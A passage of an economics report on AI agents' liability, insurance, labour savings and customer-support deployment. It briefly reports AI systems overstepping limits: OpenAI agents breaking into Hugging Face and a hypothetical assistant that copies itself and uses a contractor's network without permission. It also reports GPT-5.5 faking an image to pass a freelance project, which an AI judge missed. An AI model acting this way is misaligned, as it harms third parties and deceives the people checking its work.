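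A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament was still split in October 2026. Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. For now, people who lose only money because of an agent must mostly rely on contracts and national law.

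### A refund and a legal opinion

If an agent gets 0.5% of refunds wrong and each error costs the shop $40, the expected loss is $0.20 per refund. If an AI-written legal opinion has a 1% chance of an error that costs the law firm $500,000, the expected loss is $5,000 per opinion, which is 25,000 times as large even though the error rate is only twice as high.

A check that caught every bad refund would be worth $0.20, which pays for 24 seconds of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, so the shop should let the agent work alone. For the legal opinion, suppose a lawyer's review costs $1,200 and catches 90% of the errors. The review prevents $4,500 of expected loss and is worth paying for as long as the error rate is above about 0.27%. If a lawyer would charge $4,000 to write the opinion, using the agent saves the firm $2,300 with a review but loses it $1,000 without one. These figures leave out the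 price of the agent and the lawyer's own mistakes.

The law firm could try to recover its losses from the vendor, but contracts usually limit this. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance-industry report that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees, though this evidence is second-hand. If the firm relies on 1,000 unreviewed opinions, it should expect ten errors costing $5 million in total. If it pays $60,000 a year for the tool, the vendor would owe at most 1.2% of the loss under such a cap.

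The same cap could cover all the expected losses from refunds. A shop that pays $0.20 per refund for 100,000 refunds a year spends $20,000 on fees and expects $20,000 in losses. The vendor could promise to repay every wrong refund, charge $0.40 per refund, and expect to earn the same.

Vendors do accept some large risks. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produced. Much of that risk comes from how the developer trained the model, which customers cannot control. The harm from a wrong answer depends more on how the customer uses it, so a vendor has less reason to accept that risk without a limit.

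### Is a narrow job easier to insure?

Insurance lets a business pay a regular premium instead of bearing a rare large loss, but some insurers want less exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurers can choose whether to use them, so their introduction alone does not show how many businesses have lost cover.

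Other companies sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard. Both companies need to measure how well an agent works, which is easier when it does one well-defined job.

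An insurer that finds 50 errors in 10,000 refunds can estimate an error rate of about 0.37% to 0.66%. At $40 per error, the expected loss is $0.15 to $0.26 per refund, which is precise enough to set a price. Three errors in 300 legal opinions give a wider range of about 0.2% to 2.9%, or $1,000 to $14,500 per opinion at $500,000 per error. A general assistant is harder to price because next month's tasks may be quite different from those the insurer tested. Hadfield and Koh compare the goals that designers give an AI agent to an incomplete contract, which cannot cover every situation. A broader job is likely to include more situations that nobody specified or tested.

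This only partly supports the claim that liability favours narrow scope, because writing legal opinions is also a narrow job. Refunds are easier to insure than legal opinions because each error costs little and there are enough cases to measure the error rate. A general assistant that can spend at most $100 and can contact only its user might be easier to insure than an agent that writes only legal opinions. Narrow scope helps when it limits the damage or makes the error rate easier to estimate.

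Narrowing an agent's job does not prevent many errors from happening at once. Suppose an update raises the error rate of a shop's refund agent to 20% for a day, and the agent handles 5,000 refunds that day. The shop loses $40,000 instead of the usual $1,000, and other shops using the same model may have the same problem. An insurer can usually assume that most of its customers won't claim at the same time, but that assumption is less safe when so many products run on models from three developers. A daily limit on refunds would reduce the loss more than a narrower job would.

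### When the firm does not bear the loss

Liability does little to restrain a firm if few of the people it harms make a claim. Moffatt waited 15 months after booking for a ruling worth C$812. If one in fifty customers with a similar loss won a similar claim, the airline would expect to pay about C$16 for each misleading answer. Regulators can make errors much more expensive. Astris Law cites an Australian case in which the travel site Trivago was ordered to pay A$44.7 million in penalties for conduct that included how its algorithm ranked hotels.

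Weak enforcement could also change the law firm's decision. If the firm had to pay for only 10% of the losses from bad opinions, its expected loss would fall from $5,000 to $500. The $1,200 review would then save the firm only $450, so the firm would have no financial reason to buy it. The review is worth its cost to the firm only if the firm bears at least 27% of the loss. Lawyers also have a professional duty to check their work, but many other users of AI do not.

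An injured third party may not know whose agent was responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who accepts an assistant's offer to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and works with agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change.

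Some argue that the law must connect each agent's actions to a human, but that this will not be enough as agents run longer with less monitoring. An agent might secretly do something harmful to reach its goal. They propose companies that humans own but AI systems run, so that the agents in charge would lose resources they need if they caused harm.

Ordinary liability may still work for commercial agents, because an owner who has to pay for all the harm an agent causes has a reason to restrict its permissions, even without being able to predict each action. Liability is more likely to fail if owners can escape it by showing that they took reasonable care, or if the damage is more than they can pay.

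Harm to third parties is already a practical problem. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

There is little direct evidence of how much liability has restricted agents so far. Many of the builders Pan and colleagues interviewed limited their agents' permissions, as liability would encourage. But they explained these limits mainly by reliability, which builders have reason to care about even without legal risk because an unreliable agent can be a poor product.

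### Effects on autonomy, horizon and generality

Liability reduces autonomy most when errors are expensive and the firm deploying the agent must pay for them. The firm may still let the agent handle small cases alone and require approval above a certain sum. But some approvals may exist mainly to protect the vendor, which can argue that a user who approved a purchase made the decision. The EU directive allows courts to reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, so an approval button may shift some of the loss to users even if they click it without reading. Frequent approvals therefore don't always mean that buyers want less autonomy.

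Whether liability favours shorter tasks depends on how the damage grows during a task. If every action has the same small chance of causing the same loss, a task with 100 actions has ten times the expected loss of a task with ten, but it also does about ten times as much work, so liability gives no reason to prefer shorter tasks. Liability does favour them if early errors cause later ones, or if the damage keeps growing until somebody notices it. A spending limit or a check partway through can reduce this risk without shortening the task.

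Giving an agent more kinds of work is likely to raise liability costs more when nobody supervises it. Suppose insurance for a supervised agent costs $1 per task if it does one kind of work and $2 if it does ten, while insurance for an unsupervised agent costs $2 and $8. The extra breadth then adds $1 per task with supervision and $6 without. At prices like these, a buyer who otherwise valued autonomy and generality separately would treat them as substitutes, because having one makes the other more expensive to add. The effect would be much weaker if injured people rarely filed claims, or if strict limits kept every possible loss small.

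## When do labour savings favour a dedicated agent over a general assistant?

A buyer accepts the costs of checking and insurance because an agent saves on wages. The saving depends on the wage, the number of cases and the share the agent finishes.

Take an insurance form that occupies a clerk for 12 minutes at $30 an hour, which is $6 of labour. A dedicated agent finishes 75% of the forms and leaves the rest to the clerk, so it saves an average of $4.50 per form, or $4 after $0.50 of running costs. If the agent costs $500,000 to build, it pays for itself after 125,000 forms:

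**break-even volume = cost to build ÷ net saving per case**

| Change to the example | Net saving per form | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | 125,000 |
| The agent finishes only 50% | $2.50 | 200,000 |
| The clerk earns $60 an hour | $8.50 | About 59,000 |
| Building costs $50,000 | $4.00 | 12,500 |
| A general assistant would already save $1 | $3.00 extra | About 167,000 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because a firm without a dedicated agent can still give its clerk ChatGPT or Claude. The dedicated agent then has to recover its cost solely from what it saves beyond the general assistant's savings.

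At a saving of $4 per form, an insurer with 300,000 forms a year would recover the $500,000 cost of a dedicated agent in five months, while a broker with 5,000 would need 25 years. Variety has the same effect as low volume because each kind of task needs its own agent. If the 125,000 cases were spread across 50 kinds of task, 50 agents would cost $25 million and still save only $500,000. A general assistant that saved $1 per case would be a much better purchase.

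A task that is rare in one firm may still be common across an industry. A vendor with 100 small brokers as customers can spread the cost of building an agent over 500,000 forms a year. General assistants are therefore most useful for work that few firms share, or work that firms do so differently that a vendor would have to rebuild the agent for every customer.

### Why finishing a job can be worth more than helping with most of it

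Suppose an application involves five steps of six minutes each, or $15 of a clerk's time. An agent that does the first four steps saves 20 minutes, or $10, because the clerk needs four minutes to read the file before doing the last one. An agent that does all five saves the full $15, so the last step accounts for a third of the saving, though it is a fifth of the work.

Labour savings also depend on the number of clerks, because firms employ whole people. If ten clerks work only on these applications, the partial agent leaves enough work for 3.3 of them, so the firm can manage with four. An office with one clerk still needs that clerk, and it saves nothing unless the clerk can do other useful work in the time freed.

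Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, develop a theory of when to give AI several steps in a row and check only the last, an arrangement they call a chain. A data scientist, for example, could ask for a report and leave AI to fetch and analyse the data. If the final check takes time *t*, including the time to write the request, and the steps succeed with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the worker repeats the whole chain until it succeeds:

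**expected time = *t* ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × …)**

In one example, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. The AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking the last step takes 4 units. Considered separately, the first two steps take less time by hand, and the whole job takes 35.4 units on average. If the AI does all three, the average is only 15.6 units, even though about three attempts in four fail. The AI does the middle step, despite doing it badly, because a person doing that step would interrupt the AI's run and end up doing the first step by hand as well.

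This result holds only if retries take little labour and each one succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, a system that misreads a file may misread it again. The final check must also stay quick, because if it took more than 9.1 units, doing the steps separately would take less labour. Demirer and colleagues recognise that a longer chain might take longer to check, but argue that adding a step would still save labour if the extra checking took less labour than doing that step on its own.

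The order of the steps matters too. Another of their examples has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that suit it badly. When the two kinds alternate, the firm's cheapest choice is to do everything by hand, at a cost of 28. When the two suitable steps are adjacent, the firm can chain them and the cost falls to about 24. The number of steps AI can do is therefore a poor guide to how much labour it will save.

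To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined human ratings of what AI can do with Anthropic's data on what people use it for. They took the order of the steps partly from business documents and partly from a language model. The steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than chance would predict. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do the ones whose neighbouring steps it also did. This comparison makes it less likely that the type of work alone explains the pattern. However, the results are correlations, and neighbouring steps may share other advantages, such as records that are already digital.

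An agent that handles a longer chain of steps needs more autonomy, a longer horizon and some generality, but only across the tasks in one workflow. Under the theory, a firm has no reason to pay more for a reporting agent that can also do unrelated tasks, such as planning a holiday.

### When the person who stays becomes more valuable

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives a reason to keep a worker for the tasks that aren't automated. Gans and Goldfarb assume that the quality of a job's result is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task spoils the whole. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better.

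Suppose a worker spends three hours on each of three tasks and does each at quality 1. If the result is the product of the three qualities, it is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A machine then takes over one task at quality 0.6, and the worker spends four and a half hours on each of the other two. If quality rises in proportion to time, the result is 0.6 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.35. The job improves by 35% even though the machine is much worse than the worker at the task it took over.

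This works only if extra care adds value. Spending longer on a correct refund doesn't improve it, and without the improvement in the other two tasks the result would fall to 0.6. So the case for an agent that finishes the whole job is strongest for routine work. In jobs such as research or management, a firm may gain more from an assistant that takes over the chores. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, in which Gans explains the theory, gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling.

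Gans and Goldfarb also find that a firm may need to automate several tasks together, even when the machines improve gradually. Demirer and colleagues similarly predict that better AI may change little until it is reliable enough for a longer chain of tasks, and that the firm then reorganises the work all at once.

### What has assistance saved?

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known field study of AI assistance, followed 5,172 customer support workers at a company that introduced an AI tool in stages, mostly in 2020 and 2021. The tool, which used technology that is now very old, suggested replies that workers could use or ignore. Access to it raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average, and less experienced workers gained the most.

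Resolving 15% more issues per hour means each issue takes 13% less labour. That would save $0.78 on the $6 insurance form, compared with an average of $4.50 from an agent that finished three quarters of the forms alone. The support tool was also a specialised product, so the study measures the value of low autonomy in a narrow job and is not direct evidence about general assistants.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked 2023 and 2024 surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, to official employment records. Users of general chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. The study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

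For an employee who costs $60,000 a year, saving 3% of working time is worth $1,800 a year, which would easily pay for an ordinary subscription. But the employer gains only if the employee uses that time productively. A general assistant can therefore be worth buying without visibly affecting the wage bill.

Newer models help more than older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to make an AI training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models on a single task, so it does not measure the total saving from AI, but it suggests that the Danish figure is out of date for some technical work.

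### Can AI replace a whole project?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether AI can finish paid freelance work, with 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives their median length as 11.5 hours and median price as $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

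At launch, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Fable 5. The latest scores, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, are 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better test conditions explain some of the improvement. The original tests allowed $30 of computing per project, whereas Fable 5 had up to $150 and a second AI agent to criticise its work.

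A client who tries AI first must still hire a freelancer when it fails. The newer model succeeds 41.3% of the time, so trying it on a $200 project saves an average of $83 in freelancer fees. The attempt is worthwhile only if computing and checking the work cost less than that in total. At Fable 5's success rate, the spending limit was $32. For a project at the average price of $633, the newer model's limit is $261, assuming it succeeds equally often on expensive projects.

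The check would probably have to involve a person. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25%. People would therefore have rejected at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the fraud was obvious only to someone who opened the 3D model.

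Success rates did not fall as projects got longer, measured by the time a professional would need. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. If this pattern continues, long projects will be the most attractive to automate, because each success saves more money. But the pattern may change as models improve, since the models tested failed at least 84% of the time.

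This market also favours general systems. A $500,000 agent for designing rings would need 2,500 commissions to break even, even if it saved the full $200 fee each time. Few clients or vendors would build a separate agent for each type of project in the index.

The index leaves out a lot of ordinary work, including anything that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job, which includes finding out what the client wants.

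Tests on an employer's own work give similar results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The leading models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. An employer whose model scores 65% doesn't save 65% of the wage, because an employee has to find and fix what the model got wrong.

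### Do the savings show up in jobs and profits?

American companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The companies gave these reasons themselves, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. The number is also small, since US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Anthropic's Peter McCrory saw no significant impact on the US labour market as of July.

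National figures could hide losses in particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to study American workers aged 22 to 25, and found that their employment had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other occupations. The decline was concentrated where people used AI to automate work rather than to help them do it. This fits the idea that AI that finishes tasks saves more labour than AI that assists with them, although the study could not observe which products each employer had bought.

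For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a team of university and central-bank economists led by Yotzov surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported that AI had had no impact on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, Potts (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's findings on AI in the workplace also fall short of the industry's claims. Neither the economists nor the bank sells AI, which makes their evidence more credible than a vendor's estimate of what its customers save.

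Company accounts also provide evidence against large savings across whole companies. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, describes an analysis by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, which found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had stayed flat across 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. These figures don't rule out large savings on particular tasks. If customer support accounts for 3% of a company's payroll, an agent that halves support payroll reduces the total by only 1.5%. Competition may also force companies to pass their savings on to customers, which would keep both margins and revenue per worker down.

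### Is breadth worth paying for?

Labour savings most clearly favour autonomy, at least in routine work, because a firm can stop paying for a person's time only when that person no longer has to spend it on the job. A longer task horizon adds to the savings mainly until the agent can finish the whole job. After that, there are no hand-offs left to remove, and two short jobs are worth as much as one long job that takes the same amount of labour.

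In wage savings alone, generality is worth more when the system can finish work by itself. Imagine a firm with two large tasks that take 100,000 hours a year between them, and 500 small tasks that take 200 hours each. At $30 an hour, a small task costs $6,000 a year, far too little to justify a $500,000 dedicated agent. A general assistant that saved 3% of the time on the small tasks would save $90,000 a year. A general agent that finished 41% of that work to an acceptable standard would save $1.23 million. Extending a product from the two large tasks to the 500 small ones is therefore worth almost 14 times as much if the product can work alone.

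Better models may make it cheaper for a general assistant to cover many tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI performed on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. A firm could therefore get better results on hundreds of small tasks without paying to develop an agent for each.

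The firm would still have to specify, check and insure the work. In the example, the general agent saves $2,460 a year on each small task and the assistant saves $180, so the firm should keep the assistant if letting the agent work alone adds more than $2,280 a year to the cost of a task. That limit equals 76 hours of an employee's time on a task that takes only 200 hours a year, and a few minutes of checking per case could easily exceed it.

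## How much do businesses let customer support agents do alone?

Customer support handles enough routine work to make an unsupervised agent worth its cost. In *Customer service shifts toward agentic AI*, Veiga (2026) quotes the analyst Bob Laliberte, who considers contact centres a good proving ground because they handle many interactions and spend heavily on labour. Laliberte adds that failures there are highly visible and can damage customers' trust.

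Specialist vendors such as Sierra, Decagon and Fin sell agents that answer a company's customers by chat, email or phone. Fin began as a product of the software company Intercom, which has since renamed itself Fin. Larger software companies, including Salesforce and Zendesk, also sell support agents.

### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a pair of boots arrives with a broken zip, and the customer asks the shop's agent for an $80 refund. The agent has to identify the customer, read the returns policy, issue the refund in the order system and confirm it. If it can't, it escalates, which means handing the conversation to a person. The model makes some of the decisions in this process, and the shop makes the others in advance.

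| Step | What the model decides | What the shop fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Which order the message is about | The customer must enter a code sent to the email address on the order |
| Read the policy | Whether a broken zip counts as a fault | Ordinary code calculates whether the order is less than 60 days old |
| Act in the order system | Whether to offer a refund or a new pair | The refund tool works only on this customer's orders, up to $100 |
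| Confirm | How to word the message | The customer must agree before the money moves |
| Escalate | Whether the customer seems frustrated | Any request for a person, or for more than $100, goes to staff |

Some of these limits are only written instructions, which a model may fail to follow. Others are permissions in the shop's software. If the refund tool rejects anything above $100, the agent can't use it to issue a larger refund, even if it misreads the policy or a customer tricks it.

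Support products let buyers write these limits themselves. Decagon's customers use Agent Operating Procedures, which Sacra's *Decagon vs Sierra* describes as conditional workflows that non-engineers can build to control escalations and actions in other systems. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* explains a similar feature, Agent Script, which can make an agent look up a customer's membership status and order history but leaves the agent free to interpret the request and write the reply. *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sierra's agents can now take card payments.

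The agent in the boots example has high autonomy because no employee approves its actions. But it makes few decisions itself, because whoever wrote the procedure made most of them beforehand.

Customers also catch some errors themselves, at no cost to the shop. A customer will complain if the $80 refund never arrives but may well keep quiet if $160 arrives, so the shop needs its own protection against errors in the customer's favour. Capping refunds is cheaper than having a clerk read every case.

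### Who pays when the agent doesn't finish?

Several vendors use outcome pricing, charging for each finished result. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) argues that this works only if the software is highly autonomous and both sides can attribute the result to it. Sierra has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, because if an employee finishes the job, the vendor and the buyer can easily disagree about whether the vendor earned its fee.

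Fin charges $0.99 per outcome for chat and email. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. The vendor applies these rules, but the buyer can look up every conversation it paid for. Fin cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, and it normally charges nothing if the customer asks for a person. But some buyers set Fin to collect information before it hands a customer over, and if the customer stops replying at that point, Fin counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

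In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's staff recall that buyers in early 2023 hesitated to pay for something that might not work. Outcome pricing moves that risk to the vendor. Suppose a shop has 100,000 conversations a year, and the vendor spends $0.30 on computing for each, whether or not the agent resolves it. The shop could pay $0.75 per conversation or $0.99 per resolution.

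| Share resolved | Shop's bill at $0.75 per conversation | Shop's bill at $0.99 per resolution | Vendor's margin at $0.99 per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | $75,000 | $75,240 | $45,240 |
| 50% | $75,000 | $49,500 | $19,500 |
| 30% | $75,000 | $29,700 | −$300 |

The shop pays about the same under either price if the agent works well, but the vendor loses most of its margin if the agent works badly. The shop can therefore try the agent without predicting how good it will be.

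Outcome pricing gives the vendor a much stronger reason to finish more conversations than to get them right, because the vendor takes on little of the risk of the agent's mistakes. If a bad refund costs the shop $40, the vendor loses at most its $0.99 fee, and only if someone notices. Under Fin's definition, even the misleading answer from Air Canada's chatbot would have counted as a resolution if Moffatt had left the chat without asking for more.

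An agent can also look better than it is when customers leave without replying. Suppose Fin counts 760 of 1,000 conversations as resolved, and in 460 of those the customer left without replying. If one in ten of those 460 customers gave up and phoned the shop later, at $6 per call, the shop would spend $276 on top of its $752 Fin bill. It might also still be charged for those conversations, because the rule for cancelling Fin's charge covers only customers who return to the same conversation.

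On 12 March 2026 Intercom broadened its definition of success and began charging the same $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the buyer designed to end with a person. For example, Fin might gather the facts about a disputed transaction and leave the decision to an employee. Unplanned escalations are still free. Intercom used to earn nothing from planned handoffs either. Now it can earn the fee from a less autonomous agent, so outcome pricing no longer always pushes towards more autonomy.

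Sierra's terms are similar but less public. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* says that Sierra and its customer agree on the criteria in advance, and that in most cases an unresolved or escalated conversation costs nothing. Sierra may instead charge per conversation for simple work such as routing callers. *Sierra AI Pricing*, by Sierra's competitor Fin, says that Sierra publishes no price per outcome and estimates its set-up fees at $50,000 to $200,000.

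Vendors define success so differently that their success rates are hard to compare. Intercom's *AI Customer Service Agent Pricing Comparison* notes that Zendesk introduced three tiers of resolution in May 2026 and bills only for resolutions it calls verified. Even a clear definition may miss what the buyer wants. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) points out that healthcare organisations still have to track what happens after the booking. A booking is easy to attribute to the agent, but the patient benefits only once the screening takes place.

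### How much work are companies handing over?

Sierra's revenue is good evidence that large companies want these agents. Sierra (2025) reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current contracts, seven quarters after its launch in February 2024. By October 2026 the figure had passed $400 million. On 23 November, Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) announced that the company was raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, almost double its May valuation. The valuation is 75 times the revenue, so it mostly reflects investors' expectations and is weaker evidence of what customers buy today.

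Dina (2026), in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*, reports that the American insurer Guardian Life, a recent Sierra customer, plans to use the agents for about a million calls a year to check dental benefits, as well as for payments and questions about claims. Guardian has published no targets or financial terms. If each call takes an employee six minutes, a million calls take 100,000 hours, or about a year's work for 55 people. At $30 an hour, that is $3 million in wages, enough to justify a dedicated agent even if it finishes only half of the calls.

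Sudden peaks in demand make agents even more attractive. *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (Vartabedian, 2026) describes how the insurance agency eHealth turned to voice agents after struggling with high call volumes, especially during the annual enrolment period for Medicare, the American health programme for older people. With an agent, a company can answer more calls for a few weeks without hiring and training temporary staff.

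Vendors' resolution rates are weaker evidence than their revenue. When Salesforce (2026) announced its agreement to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion, it repeated Fin's claim that its agent resolves 76% of support volume on average. That figure comes from the seller and depends on how it defines a resolution. It may also depend on which requests buyers send to the agent. A shop that gives Fin only questions about delivery times should expect a higher rate than one that gives it every request.

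### Klarna's 700 workers

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, said its chatbot, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time employees and handling two-thirds of customer service chats (Fortune, 2024). Klarna also said that conversations took two minutes instead of 11 and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. It expected the chatbot to improve profit by $40 million that year.

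The fall in repeat inquiries is the most informative of these figures, because unsatisfied customers often come back. The comparison of chat lengths is less useful, since the chatbot probably got the easier questions. That could also have inflated Klarna's estimate of how many employees' work the chatbot did. If Klarna assumed that the chats the AI handled would have taken an employee 11 minutes each, but they would really have averaged six, the chatbot was doing the work of about 380 people.

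In May 2025, Klarna began bringing human workers back into customer service. *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) described this as a reversal, but the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was putting more emphasis on high-quality human support and had not turned against AI. Soon afterwards, OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reported that Klarna was giving AI more customer service work.

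Later figures support Siemiatkowski on this point. In November 2025 Klarna said its agent was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported. In the same article, Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester said Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. But Klarna could have removed too many people and still have had good reason to leave most chats to AI.

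Klarna's workforce shrank from about 5,500 to below 3,000 between 2022 and late 2025. Computer Weekly attributes this to Klarna not replacing people who left. These figures cover every department, so they don't measure how many support jobs the chatbot replaced.

### Salesforce cuts staff, then adds scripts

The business software company Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for building agents, and uses it to answer its own customers. It put an Agentforce agent on its help site in early 2025. Later that year, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, claimed that the company had cut its support staff by 4,000, or almost half, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*.

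In a later, gentler account, Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of support engineers into growing parts of the business and left other roles unfilled. Those moves explain only a small part of the cut of 4,000, so unfilled vacancies, and perhaps dismissals, would have to explain the rest. Salesforce also claims the agent reached a 63% resolution rate over 2.6 million conversations and matched human staff on satisfaction scores.

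Late in 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions. Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports that Salesforce called this reading an oversimplification.

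Salesforce wanted tighter limits because its service agent, when given a broad mandate to be helpful, recommended competitors' software to Salesforce customers. Salesforce then banned any mention of another company's product, which made the agent useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The instruction that worked was to act in the customer's interest while remembering that the agent represented Salesforce. Salesforce compares today's agents to interns, who start with a script and get more freedom as they prove reliable.

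Salesforce is still investing in support agents. It expects to complete its purchase of Fin in the fiscal quarter that ends in January 2027, and plans to offer Fin's agent to smaller companies that want a quick setup. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that Salesforce's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in its latest quarter. That total covers AI features of every kind, not just customer support.

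Klarna made its correction by adding people for customers who need them, and Salesforce made its by adding rules. Neither went back to its old arrangement, and both still let AI finish a large share of conversations without an employee's approval.

### Does the agent get the same request right every time?

A resolution rate doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. A shop with a good average still has a problem if two customers with the same broken zip get different answers. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a public test built by researchers at Sierra, measures consistency using 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. The score depends mainly on whether the agent leaves the database in the correct final state, so a polite conversation that ends with the wrong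 refund counts as a failure.

The test repeats each task several times. Its measure, pass^*k*, is the chance that the agent succeeds on all of *k* tries at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If *p* is the agent's chance of success on a given task, then

**pass^*k* = the average of *p*ᵏ over all tasks**

GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its chance of solving the same task on all eight tries (pass^8) was only about 25%. That was a poor result for any business hoping to leave it unsupervised. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the model must have been quite dependable on some tasks and very unreliable on others. A shop could make good use of such an agent if it knew which requests the agent handled dependably and sent the rest to staff.

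Eight trials are too few to show that an agent is reliable, because one that succeeds only 69% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. For requests that arrive thousands of times a year, a business's own records are a much better guide than any benchmark.

Sierra's follow-up, *τ²-bench* (2025), added telecoms problems in which the customer also has to act, such as by changing a phone setting. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on the telecoms tasks and 91.9% on the retail ones. These scores are averages for single tries, so the retail score could mean a pass^8 of 51% if all the tasks were equally hard, or almost 92% if the failures all fell on the same few tasks.

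*τ-Knowledge* (2026) is a harder test. Its agents handle banking requests and have to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents. When the test was released, the best model succeeded on only about a quarter of single tries. Newer models have probably improved on all of these scores, but the large gap between the tests suggests that finding the right rule was a bigger obstacle than following it. This is one reason for a business to give its agent a short written procedure instead of a library of policies.

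### Why support agents work alone on short, narrow jobs

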